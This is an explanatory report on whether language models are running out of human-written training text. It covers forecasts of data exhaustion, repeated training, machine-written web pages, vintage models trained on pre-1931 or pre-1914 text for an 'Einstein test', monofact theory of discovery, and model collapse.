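where *C* is the total number of operations. Epoch expected training runs of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 2028. By this formula, such a run needs about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the size Epoch expected the stock to have reached by then. Its median date for using up the stock was therefore 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model costs less to run. Epoch calculated that doing this heavily could bring the date forward to 2025.

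Progress could continue for a while after that. Epoch estimated that training ever larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

### The weakest assumptions

Epoch had to infer the number of pages in Google's index because nobody outside Google can count them. A Google executive testified in 2023 that the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Using that figure would raise the raw total to 700 trillion tokens. The error in Epoch's estimate is small compared with the uncertainty in the other two steps.

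The multiplier for repeated reading rests mainly on experiments that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They found that four passes through a text were nearly as good as four times as much new text, and that later passes were worth less and less. In their formula, a text that a model reads once and then rereads *r* times is worth

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e<sup>−*r*/15.4</sup>)

times its own size. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the text, 16 passes 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Epoch's limit of five is cautious by this formula. But the experiments used at most 900 billion tokens, and Epoch applied the result to training runs more than 400 times as large.

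Training on the same text more than once has since become normal practice. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists sources used two to six times in training, including a collection of worked mathematics used five times.

The quality adjustment is harder to defend, because what counts as usable text may depend on the size of the model. Epoch relied on a 2023 experiment in which a model did best when trained on about 10% of the original web pages, and adding the rest was no better than repeating the best part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author (Patel and Han, 2026) argue that large models have enough spare capacity to learn something even from poor text. They also argue that strict filtering forces developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less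 well than training on a larger, lower-quality collection. If they are right, the largest models have several times more usable text than Epoch estimated.

### The forecast for 2024 and what happened

An earlier Epoch forecast failed. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text in 2024 and low-quality text sometime between 2030 and 2050. It estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from filtered web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

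Earlier forecasts were right about the demand for training text but underestimated the supply. Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens in early 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion a few weeks later. But researchers had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Training on the same text several times increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

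The 2024 forecast, by contrast, has so far overestimated how fast training sets grow. If they had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest would now have about 150 trillion. The largest published figure is 40 trillion, from April 2025. The table shows some of the developers' published figures. Those up to GLM-5 come from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal website that collects such statements, and the later ones come from the developers' own reports.

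| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |
| K2-Horizon, smaller models | 2026 | 22 |

These totals are not directly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if other developers' software had split the text. About 10 trillion of the tokens in *K2-Horizon* (2026) are synthetic, meaning a model wrote them. The corpus for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes code and mathematics as well as prose. Each set therefore contains less distinct human writing than its total. Even 40 trillion tokens is only 13% of Epoch's central estimate.

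Anybody can download the models in the table. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the size of their training sets secret, and theirs may be much larger. Patel and Han write as though the largest models can take in hundreds of trillions of tokens, but they don't give a figure for any particular model. The published figures are good evidence that open developers have stopped rapidly increasing the amount of text they train on, but little evidence about the leading companies.

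### Books, private messages and Chinese

AI companies have been buying printed books in bulk. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported orders of between 1,000 and a million used books, placed through the data company ISBNdb, and some booksellers' sales rose fivefold. The Chinese technology site TMTPost summarised the report and court documents in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. In a secret project that began in early 2024, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books. Workers cut off the spines, fed the pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that this was legal for books the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit.

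Books add little to the volume of text. A book of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, so two million books come to 270 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. ISBNdb's catalogue of 111 million titles would come to about 15 trillion tokens, enough for one training set from 2024. Books are attractive as training data because editors have checked most of them, many cover subjects that few websites discuss, and those printed before 2022 were not written by chatbots.

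Paper archives are another reserve of text. The US National Archives alone holds more than 13 billion pages of records, most of them unscanned. At 300 words a page, they would come to about 5 trillion tokens. Much of the text is forms and routine letters, but it also includes details of how offices, armies and factories worked that nobody put into a book.

The largest unused supply is private. Epoch estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), more than its median estimate for the whole indexed web. Adding both would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows 2.4-fold a year and would nearly quadruple in that time. Epoch doubted that developers could use this text, because doing so would violate users' privacy, much of it is low quality, and competing companies control it. Paying people to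 write more isn't practical either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The shortage is worse in most languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English and 5% for Japanese (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*). Applying 1.3% to Epoch's raw total gives about 6.6 trillion tokens. If developers kept a fifth of those, they would have 1.3 trillion, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 used.

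That percentage greatly understates how much people write in Chinese. China has more than ten times Japan's population, so the percentage is low mostly because of where its people write. WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's biggest apps, don't share their data with outside AI developers. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

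Models can make up for part of the gap by learning from other languages. A model that has learned chemistry from English textbooks can answer questions about it in Chinese if it has read enough Chinese to know the vocabulary. It can't learn a province's land law or a regional cooking method this way if people have written about them only in Chinese.

### Machine-written pages and missing questions

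Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the public web has also been filling with text written partly or wholly by AI. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

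The first figure is lower because most web pages are old. The second is less certain, because Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages, and these may not be typical. However, a separate study of newly published websites, using the Internet Archive, also found 35%. Pew's share for .gov and .edu sites was about 1%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated from 5.1 million pages in many languages that 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew used one of the same two detectors, but its 10% is the share of pages flagged, while the 24% is corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text that they flag by mistake. Language doesn't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. Pew's 10% is therefore probably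 too low, though the corrected figure depends on how closely the texts used to measure the detectors' errors resemble ordinary web pages.

The share has also risen faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Among the few hundred most central sites, the share was 11.6%.

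None of this reduces the amount of human text that already exists, and Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008. But it makes new human text harder to find, and machine-written pages will make up part of the growth that Epoch expected by 2028. Developers try to remove some of these pages, because repeated training on such text can make a model lose rare knowledge and variety. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, describes filters for pages that software has generated in bulk or from templates.

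People are also asking fewer questions in public. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the number had fallen below 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication ifanr. Over 17 months, the share of questions without an answer rose from 19.9% to 25.7%, and the most skilled contributors were the most likely to leave.

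ifanr blames the whole fall on ChatGPT, but the number of questions had been declining for years before. A better measure of ChatGPT's effect comes from Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of its release, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped by about 25% relative to the other sites.

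Programmers now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to post on Stack Overflow. A good answer there could help thousands of later readers and every AI developer that trained models on the site, but a chatbot's answer helps one person, and the exchange stays with the company that runs the chatbot. The loss of public answers matters most for new software, which has no older discussion for models to learn from.

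### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children learn to talk from far less language than any of these models read. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded 329 American families and reported in 2017 that adults spoke about 12,300 words a day near a young child, or 18 million words by age four. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* gives an upper estimate of 105 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, which is 240,000 times the higher estimate and 1.4 million times the lower one.

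This comparison is unfair because the child doesn't learn from words alone, and the model learns about tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, none of which a four-year-old has to learn. It is more useful to ask what a model can learn from as many words as a child hears.

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first 12 years. One test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". In 2024 a model by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel scored about 86%, close to the 89% that individual people score. On another test, about which events are physically or socially plausible, it scored 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

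Yian Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in 2021. Their models learned most of the grammar in their tests from 10 million to 100 million words, but needed billions to acquire much common sense. A model can therefore learn a language without trillions of words, but it needs them to learn how the world works, because text is an inefficient source of that knowledge and most facts rarely appear in it.

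Pictures can replace some of the missing text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore occasionally between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

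The BabyLM models still learn less efficiently than children. They usually train on their corpus many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Their high scores are for recognising correct sentences, which is easier than holding a conversation.

### Why volume is a poor measure of knowledge

If a thousand websites rewrite the same news agency report, the web gains a thousand pages but knowledge of only one event. The number of bits a model needs to predict a text is also a flawed measure of knowledge, because a list of lottery results is unpredictable and so takes many bits, but a model that memorises it learns nothing useful about anything else.

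Patel and Han measured how much the choice of training text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical public training set and a typical public recipe for building a model, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored each model on ten sets of fairly easy questions. With the same recipe, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 from six years of better model design.

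Part of that gain came from gathering more pages, but much of it came from choosing them better. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection contained pages chosen by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. A filter like this may favour pages that resemble test questions, and such tests don't measure everything people want a model to know. The models were also tiny. Epoch's formula calls for about 6 billion tokens at the largest size Patel and Han tried, and Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models.

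How often a fact appears in the training text matters more than the total amount of text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many of a model's training documents were relevant to each of a set of factual questions. A model with 176 billion weights correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with around ten thousand. Another trillion tokens about popular subjects would do little to help a model with questions whose answers appear on only a few pages in the world.

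## Models trained only on text from before a past date

Ordinary language models can't show whether a society's writings contain its next discoveries, because their training text already describes every famous one. A model that explains relativity may only be repeating a textbook. Some researchers therefore train vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date, and ask them about later discoveries. If such a model works out a later discovery from the old text alone, then the society's writings did contain at least that discovery.

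### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi. A developer would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this could test for general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026). Researchers now often call it the Einstein test.

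The choice of cutoff year greatly affects how much of general relativity a model would have to discover. By 1911, mathematicians had worked out how to calculate with curved spaces, and Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on anyone in a small enough space. He used the principle in 1911 to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. A model with a 1911 cutoff would already have the central physical idea and would mainly need to find the equations. With a 1906 cutoff, it would need to find the idea too. However, Einstein published these papers in German, and the largest vintage models have learned almost entirely from English text.

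### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is less than a hundredth of the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

To measure the effect of using old text, the team trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computing power. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the test questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them closed roughly half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from poor scans and from differences in the subjects covered by the two sets of training text.

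Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to turn pictures of pages into text, and it often did this badly. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy's name has a bracket and a vertical bar in the middle. For the same computing power, a model trained on text from ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of a vintage model, so the team is building its own transcription system.

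Programming is a clean test of learning something new, because digital computers didn't exist in 1930. The researchers gave vintage models a standard set of Python problems, with a few Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This is generous, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of passing (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The vintage models still did far worse than their modern twins, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones.

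All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, talkie was given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet and had to write the function that reverses it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. This small change required working out that the second function undoes the first, in a notation that its training text did not explain.

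### Scores at an earlier cutoff

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, June 2026). Nearly 98% of the tokens came from Harvard Library's digitised books, and training went through the whole collection about 2.6 times. The table compares TypewriterLM's multiple-choice scores with those of other models, including GPT-1900, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. Guessing would score about 25%.

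| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | Easy school science | Harder school science | Everyday scenes | Everyday scenes in period prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
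| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

In the everyday scenes, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. For the last column, Luo and colleagues removed scenes that depended on modern life and had a modern language model rewrite others in old-fashioned prose. The rewriting lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12 points, leaving it less than two points ahead of talkie, although Qwen's developer reports training Qwen 3 models on about 140 times as much text. So the usual tests understate what vintage models have learned about ordinary life. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3-4B has fewer weights than talkie.

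The science scores are more relevant to the Einstein test, and they are low. A model that gets most easy school science questions wrong is unlikely to find a new theory of gravity, whatever its training text contains. The vintage models also did poorly on questions about events before their cutoffs. The better of two TypewriterLM versions gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of these events, and talkie did so for 34.5%.

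Larger vintage models would be better candidates. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. The supply of historical text is fixed, but developers can train on it repeatedly. According to a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for repeated training data, a trillion tokens are never worth more than about 16.4 trillion tokens of unrepeated text, or half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. A vintage model may therefore need a more efficient learning method to match the best modern models.

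### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Vintage models are useful only if nothing from after the cutoff gets into their training text. Talkie's developers filtered out documents with words or phrases that looked too modern. But an earlier version with 7 billion weights could still name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The version with 13 billion weights contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

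Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues found another source of later text when they traced two of TypewriterLM's answers. Library catalogues often list a journal under the year its first volume appeared, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text before 1914. This is how TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

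On the strict test, which requires the right year, the vintage models recalled at most 0.1% of events after their cutoffs. This rate may understate how many later events leaked into their training text. The only version that recalled any on this test was the TypewriterLM version that recalls 6.2% of events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events no better, about 16 may have been in its training text for every one it recalled.

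Even a tiny leak of later text could spoil the result of the Einstein test. TypewriterLM's training text is equivalent to about 400,000 books of 100,000 words each. If one in 10,000 were misdated, the collection would include 40 later books, and one of them might be a physics textbook. A small model would probably learn little from a single book, but larger models memorize rare facts better, so the problem could get worse as vintage models become good enough to be worth testing.

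Modern knowledge can also get in when a model is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude, a modern model, to score talkie's replies. After this training, the smaller version answered in the numbered-list style of modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each example reply to use only words from one passage of old text, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

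### Partial answers about light

Hla has tried to get the discoveries themselves. According to Science and Technology Daily, which draws on a report in Nature, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't make them faster, and light below a certain frequency frees none. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in packets, each with energy

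*E* = *hν*

where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. Dim violet light can therefore free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't.

One answer from Machina Mirabilis was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of packets. Most of its answers failed, and many only imitated the language of old physics books. Even the good answer is weak evidence of discovery, because old books already contained Newton's argument that light consists of particles, and the model didn't connect a pulse's energy with its frequency. Hla had also picked out the photoelectric effect for the model, and deciding which observations matter was part of the original discovery. For general relativity, he gave it even more help by describing Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift.

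An answer can also pass a reasonable-sounding test without containing any information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Researchers often accept a simplified description of a changing system if the description can predict its own future. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the description preserved measurable quantities, ruled it out every time.

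A fair Einstein test should therefore require numerical answers. General relativity predicts that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, and that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Easier targets would also help, because a model can fail to find relativity for many reasons. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets such as the helicopter, patented in 1935, and Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. A series of such targets would show how far models get as they are made larger.

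### Zahavy's argument

Some researchers expect language models to fail the test at any size. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, starts from three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- Deduction applies a rule. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- Induction infers a rule from examples. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so probably all the beans in it are.
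- Abduction guesses an explanation. These beans are white and all the beans in that bag are white, so perhaps they came from there.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that neither form of reasoning could have produced general relativity.

Learning by induction requires prediction errors, and Newton's theory of gravity made almost none. Experiments had shown that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned an extra 43 arcseconds per century, about one part in 12.5 million of the 538 million arcseconds the planet travels around the Sun in that time. Astronomers explained it by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that only reduced prediction errors would probably have made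 a similarly small repair.

Zahavy also points to a 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system.

Deduction can show what follows from assumptions, but it can't supply them. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting principles. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed him most. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Correcting this took two years.

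In Zahavy's view, the missing step was abduction based on physical imagination. Einstein pictured a person falling from a roof and realised that the person would feel no gravity. Zahavy thinks a language model can't do this because it handles words without experience of what they refer to. He proposes combining language models with simulated worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift and seeing what happens.

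The history supports Zahavy's point that observations alone didn't determine Einstein's theory, but it doesn't show that text could never have been enough. Old physics books contain many examples of people explaining puzzling results, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn something about how scientists find explanations. People had also written a lot about what falling feels like. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but that doesn't rule out other ways of finding the idea.

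Part of the jump is already within reach of AI. Zahavy divides Einstein's thought experiment into imagining an observation and then explaining it. He accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a hidden rule from a few examples, test the explaining half. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test organisers' results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). These systems are more likely to lack the other half, imagining an observation nobody has asked about. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the open mathematical problems that AI has solved since his paper don't refute it.

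Hassabis's version of the test wouldn't settle the matter either. Text from before 1911 already includes the equivalence principle, the jump Zahavy cares about, so a strong model could pass even if Zahavy is right. A cutoff before 1907 would test Zahavy's claim directly.

The failures so far are very weak evidence about what old text contains. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the text of 1911 is enough for a sufficiently capable reader. A model the size of talkie would fail, say, 99% of the time if the text is enough and always if it isn't, so its failure should lower the estimate only to 49.7%. Researchers would learn much more from a model that could solve the physics problems of its own period and still couldn't go beyond them.

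### Facts seen exactly once

Most discoveries are smaller than general relativity. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that the monofact rate of a training set determines how often a model produces true statements that weren't in it. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training text, and the rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents.

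The idea comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 30 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the text, this suggests that many others are missing from it.

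Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. They showed that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities for groups of statements match how often those statements occur, must produce false statements at roughly the monofact rate or more. But their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and under those assumptions a model could almost never discover anything.

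Uzunoglu and colleagues change this assumption. They suppose that training data makes a limited set of unseen statements plausible, and call this set the frontier. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between *α* and *β* of being true, and all other unseen statements are almost certainly false. If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.3, a model guessing on the frontier makes between 2.3 and 9 false guesses for each true one. On this theory, a model can't discover true statements on the frontier without also making mistakes.

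Let *D* be the expected share of a model's statements that are both true and new. The upper limit on *D* is

*β* × [*μ* + *κ* + √(3 ln(3/*δ*)/*N*)]

and the lower limit is

*α*(1 − *ρ*) × [*μ* − *κ* − 3e<sup>−*m*</sup>/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*N*)]

Here *μ* is the monofact rate, *κ* measures how badly calibrated the model is, and *N* is the number of documents, each containing one fact. *ρ* is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier, *m* increases with the ratio of false to true statements there, and *δ* is the chance that a limit fails.

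Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 monofacts, so *μ* is 0.2. Let *κ* be 0.02, *ρ* 0.5, *m* 20 and *δ* 0.05, with *α* and *β* as before. The upper limit is 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.0035), or about 6.7%. The lower limit is 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0054), or about 0.9%. If the monofact rate doubles to 0.4, the limits become 12.7% and 1.9%.

Nobody knows how to measure *α* and *β* for a real science, so these formulas can't predict the number of discoveries. The theory also assumes that training text contains no false statements. This is a poor description of any scientific library, especially one from 1911, when books still described Vulcan and the ether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel.

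### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

To test whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries, the researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it extra training on scientific data.

In the first experiment, a model had to name a material's exact formula from its elements, its properties and, usually, the positions of its atoms without their identities. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a copy from September 2025. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (water and hydrogen peroxide have the same combination, hydrogen and oxygen). The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in 16 attempts.

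| Share of examples with a once-seen combination | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom positions shown | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Atom positions hidden | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Raising the share from 0% to 100% added between six and seven percentage points either way, and most of the gain came above 50%. The base models assigned lower probability to the test materials than to the training ones, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the test materials. Still, a formula that is new to the database may have appeared earlier in a paper in the base model's training data.

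In the second experiment, the models were given a stretch of DNA 200 letters long and had to find the one change that would alter gene activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. There are 600 ways to replace a single letter, and insertions add many more possible changes, so guessing rarely works. Here a training sequence counted as seen once if no other example overlapped it by more than 150 letters. Both models found more of the right changes as the share of such sequences rose from 0% to 100%.

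The answer in both tasks is another example of a familiar kind of thing, such as a formula or a DNA change. The results show that a model can fill gaps in a body of knowledge, which is useful to chemists and biologists, but general relativity required a new way of describing gravity.

A simpler explanation for the results would be that once-seen combinations make the training set more varied. To check this, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements and changed only how many of them appeared once. Discovery still rose with the number of once-seen combinations. But raising that number also gave the remaining combinations more examples, from two each when no combination appeared once to six each for the other 1,000 when 4,000 did. The model may have benefited partly from those extra examples.

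When the researchers made three or five passes through the second-stage data, discovery no longer rose with the share of combinations that appeared only once in it. The extra passes helped when that share was low and hurt when it was high, and the models became less well calibrated, as the theory predicts. This could matter well beyond chemistry, since developers of large models also repeat their training text. But the experiment used only 4,000 examples, and the results may differ when training on trillions of tokens.

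Raising the share of combinations seen only once also led to more wrong formulas when the test materials came from the same copy of the database as the training examples. On the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the formulas the model produced were absent from its training set regardless of this share, and raising it corrected some of the model's wrong formulas.

Facts from another science that appeared just once in the training data helped a model only if it also trained on relevant data. A model trained on both materials and DNA generally named more materials correctly as the share of DNA sequences it saw just once rose. A model trained on DNA alone did much worse at naming materials, and changing that share made no difference.

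## Learning from machine-written text and from practice

A fact that appears only once in the training text can help a model make discoveries, but such facts are among the first to disappear when models train on text that other models wrote. Developers still use a lot of this synthetic text because people can't write fast enough to meet demand. The other way to go beyond what people have written is practice, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

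### Copies of copies

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The effect is easier to see with numbers than with text. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve and calculates their average and their variance, the mean squared distance from that average. It then draws 100 numbers from a new bell curve with that average and variance, and repeats the process.

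The numbers always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre of the curve, so the calculated variance is on average 1% too low. After 100 rounds, the expected variance as a share of the original is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

On the original curve, about one value in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the centre (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). On a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance, about one in 1,000 is that far from the centre. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds.

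Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% error, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the curve's variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of it. A typical chain has 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, although the average over many chains stays at 100% because a few of them become very wide.

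Rare facts can disappear in a similar way. If one document in a million states a fact, a new collection of a million documents drawn at the same rates has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained only on the new collection has nowhere to learn the fact.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Training on Wikipedia articles reduced the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then had it write a replacement for the whole set of articles, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with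 tails of different colours. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

Part of the loss came from how the models generated text. They searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling tokens at random, which removes rare wording even if a model has learned the original text perfectly.

### Keeping the human text

The original experiment discarded most or all of the human text after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each model's output to it. They calculated the effect exactly for linear models, which fit a simple formula to noisy data. The table gives the latest model's expected error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column follows from the same theory.

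| Models trained in succession | Newest machine output only | Machine output only, in growing amounts | Human data plus all machine output | Same total amount, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

If new output replaces the old data, each round's errors add to all the earlier ones. If the data accumulate, the output of round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, so it adds only 1/*i*<sup>2</sup> to the squared error. These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never add up to more than π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64.

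On this theory, models need not get steadily worse when their own unchecked output is added to the written stock. The harm is limited, but there is no benefit. The last two columns show that increasing the data a hundredfold with machine output leaves the error 63% higher than at the start, while the same amount of new human data would have cut it by about 99%.

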